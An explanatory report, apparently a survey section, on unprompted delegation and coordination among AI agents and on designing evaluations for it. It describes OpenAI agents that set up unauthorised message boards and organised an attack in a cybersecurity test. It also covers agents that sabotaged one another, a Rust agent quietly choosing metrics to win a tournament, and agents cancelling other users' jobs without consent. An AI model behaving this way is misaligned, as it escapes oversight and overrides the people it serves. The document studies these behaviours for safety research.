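It is also unclear what the organisation would have become. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. All 11 agents that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity then fell sharply, so the record covers only a few days of a group that was still changing its methods.

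Much of this evidence also depends on AI systems. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them, often with sub-agents of their own. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked samples by hand but often had to rely on summaries they could not fully verify.

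The investigators note that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so it may have exaggerated how impressive or well coordinated they were. It was also one of the two models in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The number of messages and the existence of assignments are fairly certain because the messages survive. Claims about why agents acted, or how much a particular assignment mattered, are less certain.

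### Messages that worked as prompts

None of the agents' original instructions asked for delegation. They told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The founder's request for ideas therefore counts as unmentioned behaviour on the prompt scale. It was less prompted than the delegation in DecisionBench, where the models had a delegation tool and a list of helpers.

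Later agents that opened the board found requests, offers and assignments from others, which became part of the text they were working from. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have treated such messages as instructions. When an agent recruited volunteers after PHASEONE[big] told it to, it was following an instruction, though one from another agent and not from a person. The number of agents that delegated is therefore a poor measure of how many would have thought of it independently.

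PHASEONE[big] falls somewhere between these positions. It had seen the board and received the founder's notes, so it knew that other agents were available and willing to cooperate. The published messages include no instruction for it to become a coordinator. Its decision to assign work on a large scale is probably the incident's best example of delegation that nobody had asked for.

The situation also made delegation unusually attractive. An agent with an impossible task gains nothing by working alone, so even unreliable help is better. The effort of explaining and checking the work often makes delegation a poor choice, but it matters much less here. These agents also had large budgets and, in the published accounts, rarely gave up. The same models might delegate far less on short tasks that they can finish.

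OpenAI later tested the model with ChatGPT's standard prompt and software scaffold, and the model's tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has not published a similar figure for unauthorised communication or delegation, so the result shows only that one closely related behaviour depended heavily on the prompt and scaffold.

### What the agents had learned in training

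The July agents were not the first to leave notes for one another. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traces the habit back to training runs in May:

| Date | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Training | An agent with a task it could not complete left a file in a shared service, apparently by accident |
| 12 May | Training | An agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking others to upload it |
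| 13 May | Training | Other agents found such notes and began to write their own |
| 26 June to 4 July | Cybersecurity test | Agents used a message board to share what they had learned |
| 6 July | Between tests | OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages |
| 8 July | Cybersecurity test | Agents set up new boards |

OpenAI's technical report describes separate agents, each with a task from OpenAI, that came across one another's notes. Fortune's earlier article, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), gave a somewhat different account, based on a talk by OpenAI executives at a security conference in Las Vegas. It reported that the model had responded to impossible training tasks by creating several copies of itself, which then worked together. That would have been a striking case of spontaneous delegation. OpenAI had also launched the agents in the July case, and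 they were already running when PHASEONE[big] found them.

After OpenAI replaced the shared service, the new agents could not read the old messages, but they created new boards within about a day of the restart. The old messages therefore cannot explain why the behaviour returned. Either the models had learned to look for such channels, or impossible tasks and a shared service were together enough to make them look for them again.

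OpenAI favours an explanation based on training. It trains its most advanced models to work together through an official collaboration tool, which lets a model start a few sub-agents and delegate tasks to them. OpenAI believes that models generalised from this training to settings where the tool was missing. In rare cases, agents without the tool began using improvised channels, often after one agent found a file that another had left as a reminder to itself. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

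An ordinary outcome reward could have had this effect if agents completed more tasks by using one another's notes. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier message board existed, so it could have learned to use other agents' notes.

OpenAI looked for signs of such learning in the chains of thought from one training run that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. This pattern fits better with reward strengthening the exchanges that helped agents complete tasks, while notes that achieved nothing stayed about as common as before. If reward had strengthened every kind of note, the overall rate should have risen too.

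This is good evidence that the behaviour changed during training but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI searched old records with monitors it had improved after the incident, and it reports no comparison run without the collaboration tool or the shared service. No one outside the company has confirmed its explanation. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. However, one OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and several said that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

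GPT-5.6 Sol agents also used the board, but neither account gives the number of agents OpenAI launched for each model, so nobody outside the company can work out which model's agents were more likely to join.

OpenAI had trained these agents to delegate through a tool, as Moonshot did with its orchestrator, but OpenAI does not say whether it rewarded delegation directly or only the finished task. If the company's account is right, the agents' use of improvised channels belongs under "favoured by an outcome reward".

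The organisation that the agents formed on the board is harder to trace to training. With the official tool, a model starts a few sub-agents to work on its own task. PHASEONE[big] had to persuade other agents, which it had not started and which had their own tasks and budgets. OpenAI's evidence of reinforcement covers agents exchanging information, but not recruiters, vetoes or assignments passed down a chain. The agents could have known such practices from pretraining text, but they had to apply them in a situation that, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody had trained them for.

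That organisation was emergent in the sense that nobody designed it, and partly emergent in the group sense, because some experiments needed several agents. Neither account shows whether the behaviour appears abruptly as models grow.

In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent consulted an outside chatbot during a training run, and OpenAI stopped the run. The company has also begun building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If a later model finds a board like this one and ignores it, that behaviour may come from training too.

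## Agents that share a workspace without assigned roles

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a shared channel on their own, and one of them began assigning work. A month later, Anthropic published experiments in which it deliberately put several copies of a model into the same workspace. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers some agents with a common goal and a forum for discussing it, and others with conflicting goals, no forum and no knowledge of one another.

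### A shared search for software faults

Anthropic gave 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could post on a shared forum, and Anthropic asked them to review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also used its standard method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

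Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, produced these results:

| Measure | Independent agents | Agents with a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Faults per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Faults per million tokens, core directories only | 3.2 | about 5 |

The group with the forum found nearly 13 times as many faults but used about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many faults per token. Much of this advantage arose because Anthropic had told the independent agents to search the core directories of each project, while the group could search anywhere and found roughly half of its faults outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when only faults in the core directories are counted, as in the last row of the table. The group is still slightly ahead on the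 rounded figures, but a count as small as 21 could easily have been several higher or lower in another run.

Anthropic also calls the methods "largely complementary" because only 12 faults were found by both. However, the independent agents found only 21 faults in total, so the group also found more than half of them. Results from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, are better evidence that the methods complement each other. Its group found 41 faults. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the LessWrong forum, Anthropic's chart shows that the independent agents found 14, only 3 of which the group also found.

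The experiment can't show how much the forum helped, because the group also had a longer run, review by other agents and the freedom to choose where to search. A fairer comparison would give 45 agents the same freedom and number of tokens but no forum. Anthropic doesn't report running this comparison.

Anthropic writes that the agents built tools for themselves and learned to specialise in particular kinds of fault-finding. It doesn't name the tools or specialities, or say how many agents specialised, so outsiders can't judge how far this division of labour went. The agents may have read the forum and chosen work that others weren't doing, or each may have repeated whatever had worked for it, which would produce specialists without coordination. Anthropic expects specialisation and coordination to outperform independent search in future, but the experiment didn't show this.

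### When identical agents have to divide the work

Specialisation among these agents would be notable because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started on a shared programming project at the same time, 18 of them each created a separate line of work named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

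Agents without assigned roles can overload a resource they share. In one experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all sent requests as fast as they could to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Similarity can also help agents coordinate without discussion. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The agents coordinated without being asked to, though none delegated work to another.

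Searching for faults is also easy to share, because one agent's missed fault doesn't spoil another's work. To test a task whose parts depend on each other, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. One prompt told them to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad with all three.

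The models worked together in different ways. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often worked on the same files, but most of their proposed changes never reached the shared code, in many cases because they conflicted. With 80 agents, the two models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models in this test, both shared files and got its changes accepted.

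Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview found a workable division of labour, since agents that each own separate files rarely get in one another's way. But this division avoids the harder parts of cooperation, because an agent that never touches another agent's file doesn't have to understand what that agent is trying to do.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In its experiment on conflicting goals, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one codebase and told each to rewrite the program in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

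Every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing its work, and the agents began to sabotage one another and protect their own changes. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

- force, where one agent shut the others out
- passivity, where all but one agent refused to take part
- truce, where all three agreed on a way to settle the conflict
- no settlement within the four hours

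Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. According to the LessWrong commentary, Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, even though Mythos Preview is more powerful. When Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled, they mostly did so within two hours.

The 98 per cent figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, and that being good at carrying out a task doesn't make a model better at coordinating.

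Many truces began when an agent realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents had no forum, so they left messages in files and in the notes that accompany changes to code. They apologised, removed the harmful changes, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed another solution, a tournament in which each would submit a version of the program in its own programming language and the best-performing version would win. The agent working in Rust expected to do well. It looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". In the example Anthropic describes, Rust won and the other two agents conceded.

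The agents that lost the tournament kept the agreement even though nobody could have forced them to, but this meant abandoning their users' instructions. A user who had asked for the program in Go might have had a good reason unrelated to speed. The tournament resolved the conflict more neatly than the truces in which agents asked a human to decide, but those truces left the choice with the people who had given the instructions.

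### How much of this was spontaneous?

The prompts shaped the agents' behaviour to very different degrees in the two experiments. For the fault search, Anthropic provided the forum and asked for peer review, so it partly enabled and partly instructed that kind of cooperation. The tools and the specialisation are more likely to have been unprompted, because Anthropic's description of the prompt doesn't mention them, but Anthropic hasn't published the exact wording.

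In the conflict over the codebase, the instructions gave each agent no reason to expect others, and Anthropic supplied no rule for settling disputes. The truces and the tournament therefore count as unmentioned behaviour on the prompt scale. They are some of the clearest examples of agents devising their own arrangements. The agents agreed on a procedure and accepted its result, but none delegated a subtask to another.

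It is unknown where the truces and the tournament fall on the training scale. Anthropic calls the tournament "an emergent behavior" but doesn't say whether it trained Mythos 5 to work with other agents. Other training could also have encouraged truces. A model that has learned to stop and ask when its instructions seem to conflict with someone else's would often call a truce here, even if it had never worked with another agent. The idea of a tournament also appears in pretraining text, since programmers often settle arguments about languages by comparing how fast the programs run.

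The differences between models hint that training mattered. Sonnet 5 reached truces more often than Mythos Preview and shared code better in the game experiment, but Mythos Preview should have done better at both if the results depended only on general ability. A change in post-training is the obvious candidate, though later pretraining text, which contains more about agents working together, could have had a similar effect.

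A truce may also be easier to reach when all three agents run on the same model, because each agent might well have made the same proposals it receives from the others. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and often different developers. The 98 per cent figure might be lower in such a mixed group, but Anthropic has not reported testing one.

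### Good alone, worse in pairs

Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise automatically from greater intelligence or from good behaviour by individual agents. One of its tests supports this well. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups failed because members kept decisive facts to themselves or gave way to the majority.

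Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, found a similar loss in pairs of agents. They tested 32 models on small mazes, each six squares by six, in the following way:

1. They made two copies of a maze and hid about half the squares in each, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze.
2. A model first tried to solve the maze alone, with both copies in front of it.
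3. Two copies of the same model then tried it together. Each saw only one of the maps, and they had to agree on every move.
4. Another model read the conversation and extracted the route, which a program checked against the real maze.

The score measures how much of the distance to the goal the agents covered:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a-b}{a}$$

Here $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and $b$ is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75.

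Almost all the models did reliably worse in pairs than alone. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 still scored 0.88, but pairs of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which could solve the mazes alone, scored only 0.39. Many pairs never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave the row first and the other gave the column first, so they disagreed about where the walls were.

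Neither model was assigned to lead, and the score depended a great deal on which one spoke first. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 began and 0.62 when the smaller model did. As the first speaker, o3 usually set out a coordinate system and described its whole map. When it had to reply to a vague opening, it tended to copy the smaller model's style and plan one move at a time. Davidson and colleagues also tested having o3 write only the opening message, then replacing o3 with a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini. That single message raised the score substantially, so the smaller model could cooperate much better than it did when it had to organise the conversation itself.

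These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still have the problem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks that each model could complete alone. Scores fell by 20.2 to 46.6 percentage points when a teammate was designed to cause a problem. Such teammates make the test harder than the mazes, so the two declines can't be compared directly.

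A pair may also fail because one model could help the other but doesn't. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where helping had no downside for the helper and the models were instructed to help. More capable models did not cooperate more, and o3, which had done well in the mazes, did poorly. It may have done better in the mazes because an agent there can't make progress without cooperating.

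### When each agent works for a different person

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that share a resource but serve different users. They created 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. In every scenario they compared a single agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents in some teams could send messages to one another. The results for those teams in three of the settings were:

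| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent (%) | Opus 5, team (%) | Sonnet 5, one agent (%) | Sonnet 5, team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs. In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team.

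The group may have scored lower because each agent was supposed to look after its own user, while the single agent could see every request, rather than because the agents cooperated badly. But loyalty to a user doesn't easily explain why so many agents did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 members to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT and Qwen agents were too forceful, cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent between about four and seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

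Messages did not always help either. In the clinic runs available for comparison, Opus 5 teams had a success rate of 81.0 per cent without messaging and 69.5 per cent with it. Agents that could not send messages could still read shared notes about the patients, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

The teams improved a great deal when someone gave them a leader or an order of priorities. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own, which raised the scores of Claude teams of every size. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. For the release queue, Opus 5 agents needed no leader once they knew the order of priorities. So the agents could follow a sensible plan but seldom created one. Models that had a delegation tool but rarely used it showed the same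 gap between capability and propensity.

The chief executive in Anthropic's game experiment made no such difference. Sharing a budget mainly requires deciding which jobs come first, and a leader can do that. But the games were bad partly because the models had poor taste, and an executive running on the same model would have had the same taste.

### When extra agents stop helping

Even agents that cooperate well may gain little from it. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six sets of tasks and three model families. They kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did alone. Once that performance passed a certain level, extra agents were unlikely to improve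 the result.

An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), puts that level at about 45 per cent accuracy. In the published version, the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 per cent of the configurations used to check it, all on programming and command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule for choosing between one agent and several rather than a universal principle. Their full statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so a lot still depends on the task.

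Part of the effect comes from limited room for improvement. If an agent solves 90 per cent of the problems alone, a perfect team can raise the score by only a ninth, and the effort of coordinating can easily cancel that gain. But if the agent solves 45 per cent, a perfect team could more than double the score, so limited room can't be the whole explanation. The fixed budget probably matters too, because every message between agents uses tokens that a single agent could have used to work on the problem.

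The effect of using a team depended heavily on the structure of the task. It ranged from an 81 per cent improvement on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to a 70 per cent decline on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. By the researchers' measure, teams also multiplied errors 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked their work.

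Teams usually get a larger budget than a single agent would, as Anthropic's fault-finding group did. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building software, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in score.

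Kim and colleagues assigned the team structures themselves, so their results show when teamwork helps but not when agents will choose it. The results still give a reason to expect that stronger models will choose teamwork less often on tasks they can already do alone.

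## How to test for unprompted strategies and delegation as models grow

Most of the experiments described so far answer only part of the question. DecisionBench offered models helpers but never took the helpers away, and Kim, Gu and colleagues imposed teams on their agents, so their results don't show what the agents would have chosen. Lan and colleagues came closest to a full test when they ran DeepSeek V3.2 without a delegation tool, with the tool, and with instructions to use it. A better test would add a condition in which help is available but nobody mentions it, and some tasks on which help is useless. Evaluators could then repeat this test on each new model.

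### Tasks and conditions

The evaluator must first decide what counts as evidence of the behaviour. For delegation, the record of the agent's actions is more reliable than its chain of thought, which can misrepresent the strategy behind an answer. An agent can write that it will ask for help and never do so, or send a request without mentioning it in its reasoning. To test whether the agent used the reply, the evaluator can replace the helper's answer with a wrong one in some runs and see whether the final answer changes.

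Reasoning strategies need the same kind of check. Many of the reflective phrases that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in base models' answers did not improve those answers. An evaluator can plant an error in a half-finished solution, as Essential AI did, and count only the runs in which the model corrects it.

The tasks should come in pairs that look alike, with the behaviour useful in only one task of each pair. In one version, an agent might have to answer a separate question about each of ten long documents. In the other, each document determines what to look for in the next. Helpers can work on the separate questions at the same time, but each step in the second version has to wait for the previous one. A model that has learned to delegate whenever it sees many documents will delegate in both versions.

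The evaluator then runs every task under four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent gets | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | A delegation tool and an instruction to use it | Capability |
| Offered | The same tool with a neutral description | Propensity when the option is in view |
| Discoverable | No delegation tool, but a program on the machine can start a second agent | Propensity to look for help |
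| Unavailable | No other agent within reach | How well the agent does alone, and so what help is worth |

The total token budget should be the same in all four conditions, because an agent that delegates also uses its helpers' tokens. The last condition is harder to create for a reasoning strategy such as checking, because demanding an immediate answer removes all the reasoning, not just the checking. The nearest equivalent is to interrupt the model whenever it begins a check and make it continue without one.

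The discoverable condition needs the most care. If the evaluator puts a program called "ask_helper" in an otherwise empty folder, the name almost prompts the agent to use it, so the program should sit among many others with equally plain names. The evaluator should also wipe the machine after every run. Otherwise one agent's note becomes part of the next agent's prompt, as happened on OpenAI's message boards. The evaluator should also cut the machine off from outside networks, since an agent looking for help may search further than intended.

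### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 400 runs of each kind of task in each condition, with these invented results:

| Condition | Separate questions: delegated (%) | Separate questions: succeeded (%) | Chained questions: delegated (%) | Chained questions: succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 100 | 70 | 100 | 40 |
| Offered | 40 | 58 | 10 | 58 |
| Discoverable | 3 | 51 | 0.5 | 60 |
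| Unavailable | 0 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

Delegation raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on the separate questions and lowers it by 20 on the chained ones. The model can therefore delegate well, and when offered the tool, it delegates four times as often on the separate questions, where delegation helps. But its choice of which separate questions to delegate is no better than chance. A model that delegated a random 40 per cent of them would succeed in 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 per cent of runs, which is exactly this model's success rate. It would have done better if it had chosen the tasks where it most needed help.

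The discoverable rates of 3 and 0.5 per cent represent only 12 and 2 runs out of 400 each. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about once in 80 experiments, so the model probably does look for help more often when help is useful. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 3 per cent figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent.

Other models might produce quite different patterns, again with invented numbers:

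| Model | Gain from instructed delegation on separate questions (points) | Delegated when offered, separate / chained (%) | Delegated when discoverable, separate / chained (%) | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | Can delegate but doesn't |
| B | −5 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | Delegates badly and is right to avoid it |
| C | +20 | 90 / 88 | 0 / 0 | Has a habit that the tool triggers |
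| D | +20 | 45 / 6 | 30 / 4 | Looks for help where help is useful |

An evaluator who ran only the offered condition couldn't tell Model A from Model B, which is why DecisionBench's low rates are hard to interpret. Model C would seem to delegate the most of the four in that condition, but it never looks for help when the tool is missing. Model D would be the best evidence that a model can delegate on its own initiative, though its results wouldn't show whether training had taught it to look for help.

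Wording can change all of these rates, as it may have done in DecisionBench. Evaluators should write several versions of each prompt and report the whole range of rates. If delegation rises from 3 to 40 per cent when one phrase changes, most of the delegation is due to that phrase.

A fixed set of tasks gets easier as models improve, which can also distort comparisons between older and newer models. A model that nearly always succeeds alone gains little by delegating, so delegation would fall, and the evaluator might conclude that larger models are less inclined to delegate. To avoid this, the evaluator can lengthen the tasks until each model succeeds alone about half the time, and report results on both the fixed and the adjusted tasks.

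### Tracing the training route

The four conditions place a behaviour on the prompt scale. To place it on the training scale, a developer can run the same test on the base model, on checkpoints saved during post-training and on the final model. If delegation rises from 1 to 30 per cent after fine-tuning on examples, the examples are the likely cause. If it rises during reinforcement learning, either the reward favoured delegation directly or delegating led to better results, which were rewarded.

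Base models complicate the comparison because they use tools unreliably. One solution is to give every checkpoint the same partial record of a task, ending just before the model would decide whether to ask for help, and measure the probability that it asks next. But the record is itself a hint. Zhu and colleagues' base model, for example, reflected far more often when given reasoning from another source than it did in its own answers.

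When an ability appears during a single training run is also partly luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs at each size of Pythia, a family of small open models, with only the random starting point changed. The same ability appeared at different points in different runs. Some of the smallest models never learned a simple repetition task, although all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. A developer who sees delegation appear just after a new batch of data therefore needs several runs before attributing the change to the data.

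If the training data is public, researchers can search it for examples of the behavior. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens and OLMo-1B, a model trained on it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that traces a model's output back to matching passages in trillions of training tokens. The system looks for exact matches, so it can help check whether a phrase such as "let me double-check that" was common in the data.

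Exact matching works much less well for strategies, because people can describe the same strategy in many different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar failure with code. When the researchers renamed a snippet's variables, each new name interrupted the match, and for snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. To search for delegation, researchers would do better to have a model label a large sample of documents by what happens in them, as Gandhi and colleagues did for backtracking.

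Finding examples doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. The strongest test is to remove them and train again:

1. Label the training examples that contain the behaviour, including indirect ones.
2. Replace them with examples of the same length and subject that don't contain it.
3. Train several models on each version of the data, from different random starting points.
4. Run the four conditions on all of them.

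If delegation disappears, the examples were necessary. If it survives, either they weren't necessary or the labelling missed some. Repeating pretraining for a large model is extremely expensive, so this test is realistic mainly for post-training or for small models. OpenAI could use it to check its explanation of the July incident by repeating the reinforcement learning without the collaboration tool and seeing whether the agents still leave notes for one another.

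Outsiders can do almost none of this with a closed model. They usually don't have the base model, the checkpoints, the training data or the reward, and they can't retrain the model. They can still run the four conditions through the product's public interface and compare one version with the next. But if delegation jumps between versions, the cause could be new training, a new system prompt or a model that is better at the tasks.

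### Behaviour that is too rare to see

A test of 100 runs can easily miss a behaviour that matters in use. If a model shows the behaviour in a share $p$ of independent runs, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The rate of reflection in Zhu and colleagues' base model was 0.6 per cent. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would miss reflection 55 per cent of the time, while 10,000 runs would show about 60 cases.

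| True rate | Chance that 100 runs show no case | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Expected cases in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.01% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 0.6% | 55% | 498 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | About 3 million | 1 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the true rate when a test finds no cases. If 300 runs contain no case, the true rate is probably below about 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce at least one case 95 per cent of the time. The limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ runs.

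These figures assume that every run has the same chance of showing the behaviour, which is probably untrue of delegation. Suppose a model never looks for help on 99 per cent of tasks but does so in 60 per cent of runs on the remaining 1 per cent, perhaps because those tasks are impossible. Its average rate is again 0.6 per cent. If an evaluator runs 20 tasks 15 times each, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 20 is a task on which the model looks for help, so the 300 runs will probably miss the behaviour. With 300 different tasks run once each, the chance of missing it falls to 16 per cent, so varying the tasks is more useful than repeating them.

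In OpenAI's cybersecurity test, nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the main board were ones its models had never solved. Good practice in benchmark design would suggest removing impossible tasks beforehand, but that would have removed most of the situations in which agents asked for help.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Even when no run shows the behaviour, some prompts may come closer to producing it than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict what will happen with far more prompts than anyone has tested:

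1. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model shows the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
2. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
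4. They fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

If $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line is

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

with $a$ and $b$ taken from the fit. A straight line here means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 gives at least a 0.1 per cent chance of unprompted delegation and one in 1,000 gives at least 1 per cent. That factor is then two-thirds, and the forecast continues like this:

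| One prompt in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of delegation on that prompt | 0.1% | 1% | 4.6% | 13% | 26% |

An evaluator who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no delegation. They could still predict that a million prompts would include one on which the model delegates in about a quarter of runs.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86 per cent. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

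They also tested behaviour closer to an agent's choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05. But a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a model would do in the middle of a long task. To test delegation, evaluators could measure the probability of a tool call at the first step with fairly little compute, but for a decision two hundred steps into a run, they would have to repeat the run many times.

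Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the tested prompts and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out riskiest. They later tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by predicting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

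*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports better results with a related method on 7,725 harmful requests. But these were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, split at random between test and deployment, so almost every kind of request appeared in both, and the second assumption was nearly certain to hold. Conditions for forecasting delegation will probably be closer to those in the WildChat test, because nobody knows in advance which kinds of task will make agents look for help.

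To remedy this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. That could make a product safer to release, but it's less useful for finding out whether a model delegates spontaneously, since the training changes the behaviour under study.

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a behaviour more directly. The evaluator alters a copy of the model so that it shows the behaviour often, collects many cases from it, and weights each case according to how likely the original model was to produce the same text. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that this estimate can become unstable when the altered model rarely produces some of the original's cases, because the few that appear get enormous weights.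 For example, an altered model that always delegates through a tool would reveal little about an original that sometimes delegates by leaving notes in a shared folder.

Evaluators can also search for prompts that trigger a behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such searches show where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail.

### Models that recognise a test

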